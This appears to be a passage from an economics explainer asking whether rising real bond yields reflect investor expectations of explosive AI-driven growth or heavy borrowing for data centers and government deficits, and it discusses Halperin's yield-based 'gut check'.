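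AI may be raising yields for the more ordinary reason that companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported in August that bond sales by AI companies and governments had helped push real borrowing costs in major economies to their highest in over a decade. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead. If AI investment had been driving up long-term yields, they should have fallen when AI shares dropped sharply in early November, but they hardly moved. This is reasonable evidence against AI as the main cause, though it comes from a single week.

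Halperin calls the test a "gut check" that can rule out extreme growth soon, but not growth of 5% a year. Even for extreme growth, the result depends on what yields would be without AI. Under the table's assumptions, the rise from 2.75% to 2.95% would match a 6% chance of the jump if AI expectations caused the whole rise. If yields would be 2% without AI, the same 2.95% would match a chance of about 25%. Investors clearly aren't close to certain that explosive growth will begin within ten years, but we can't tell from current yields whether they dismiss the idea or give it a 25% chance.
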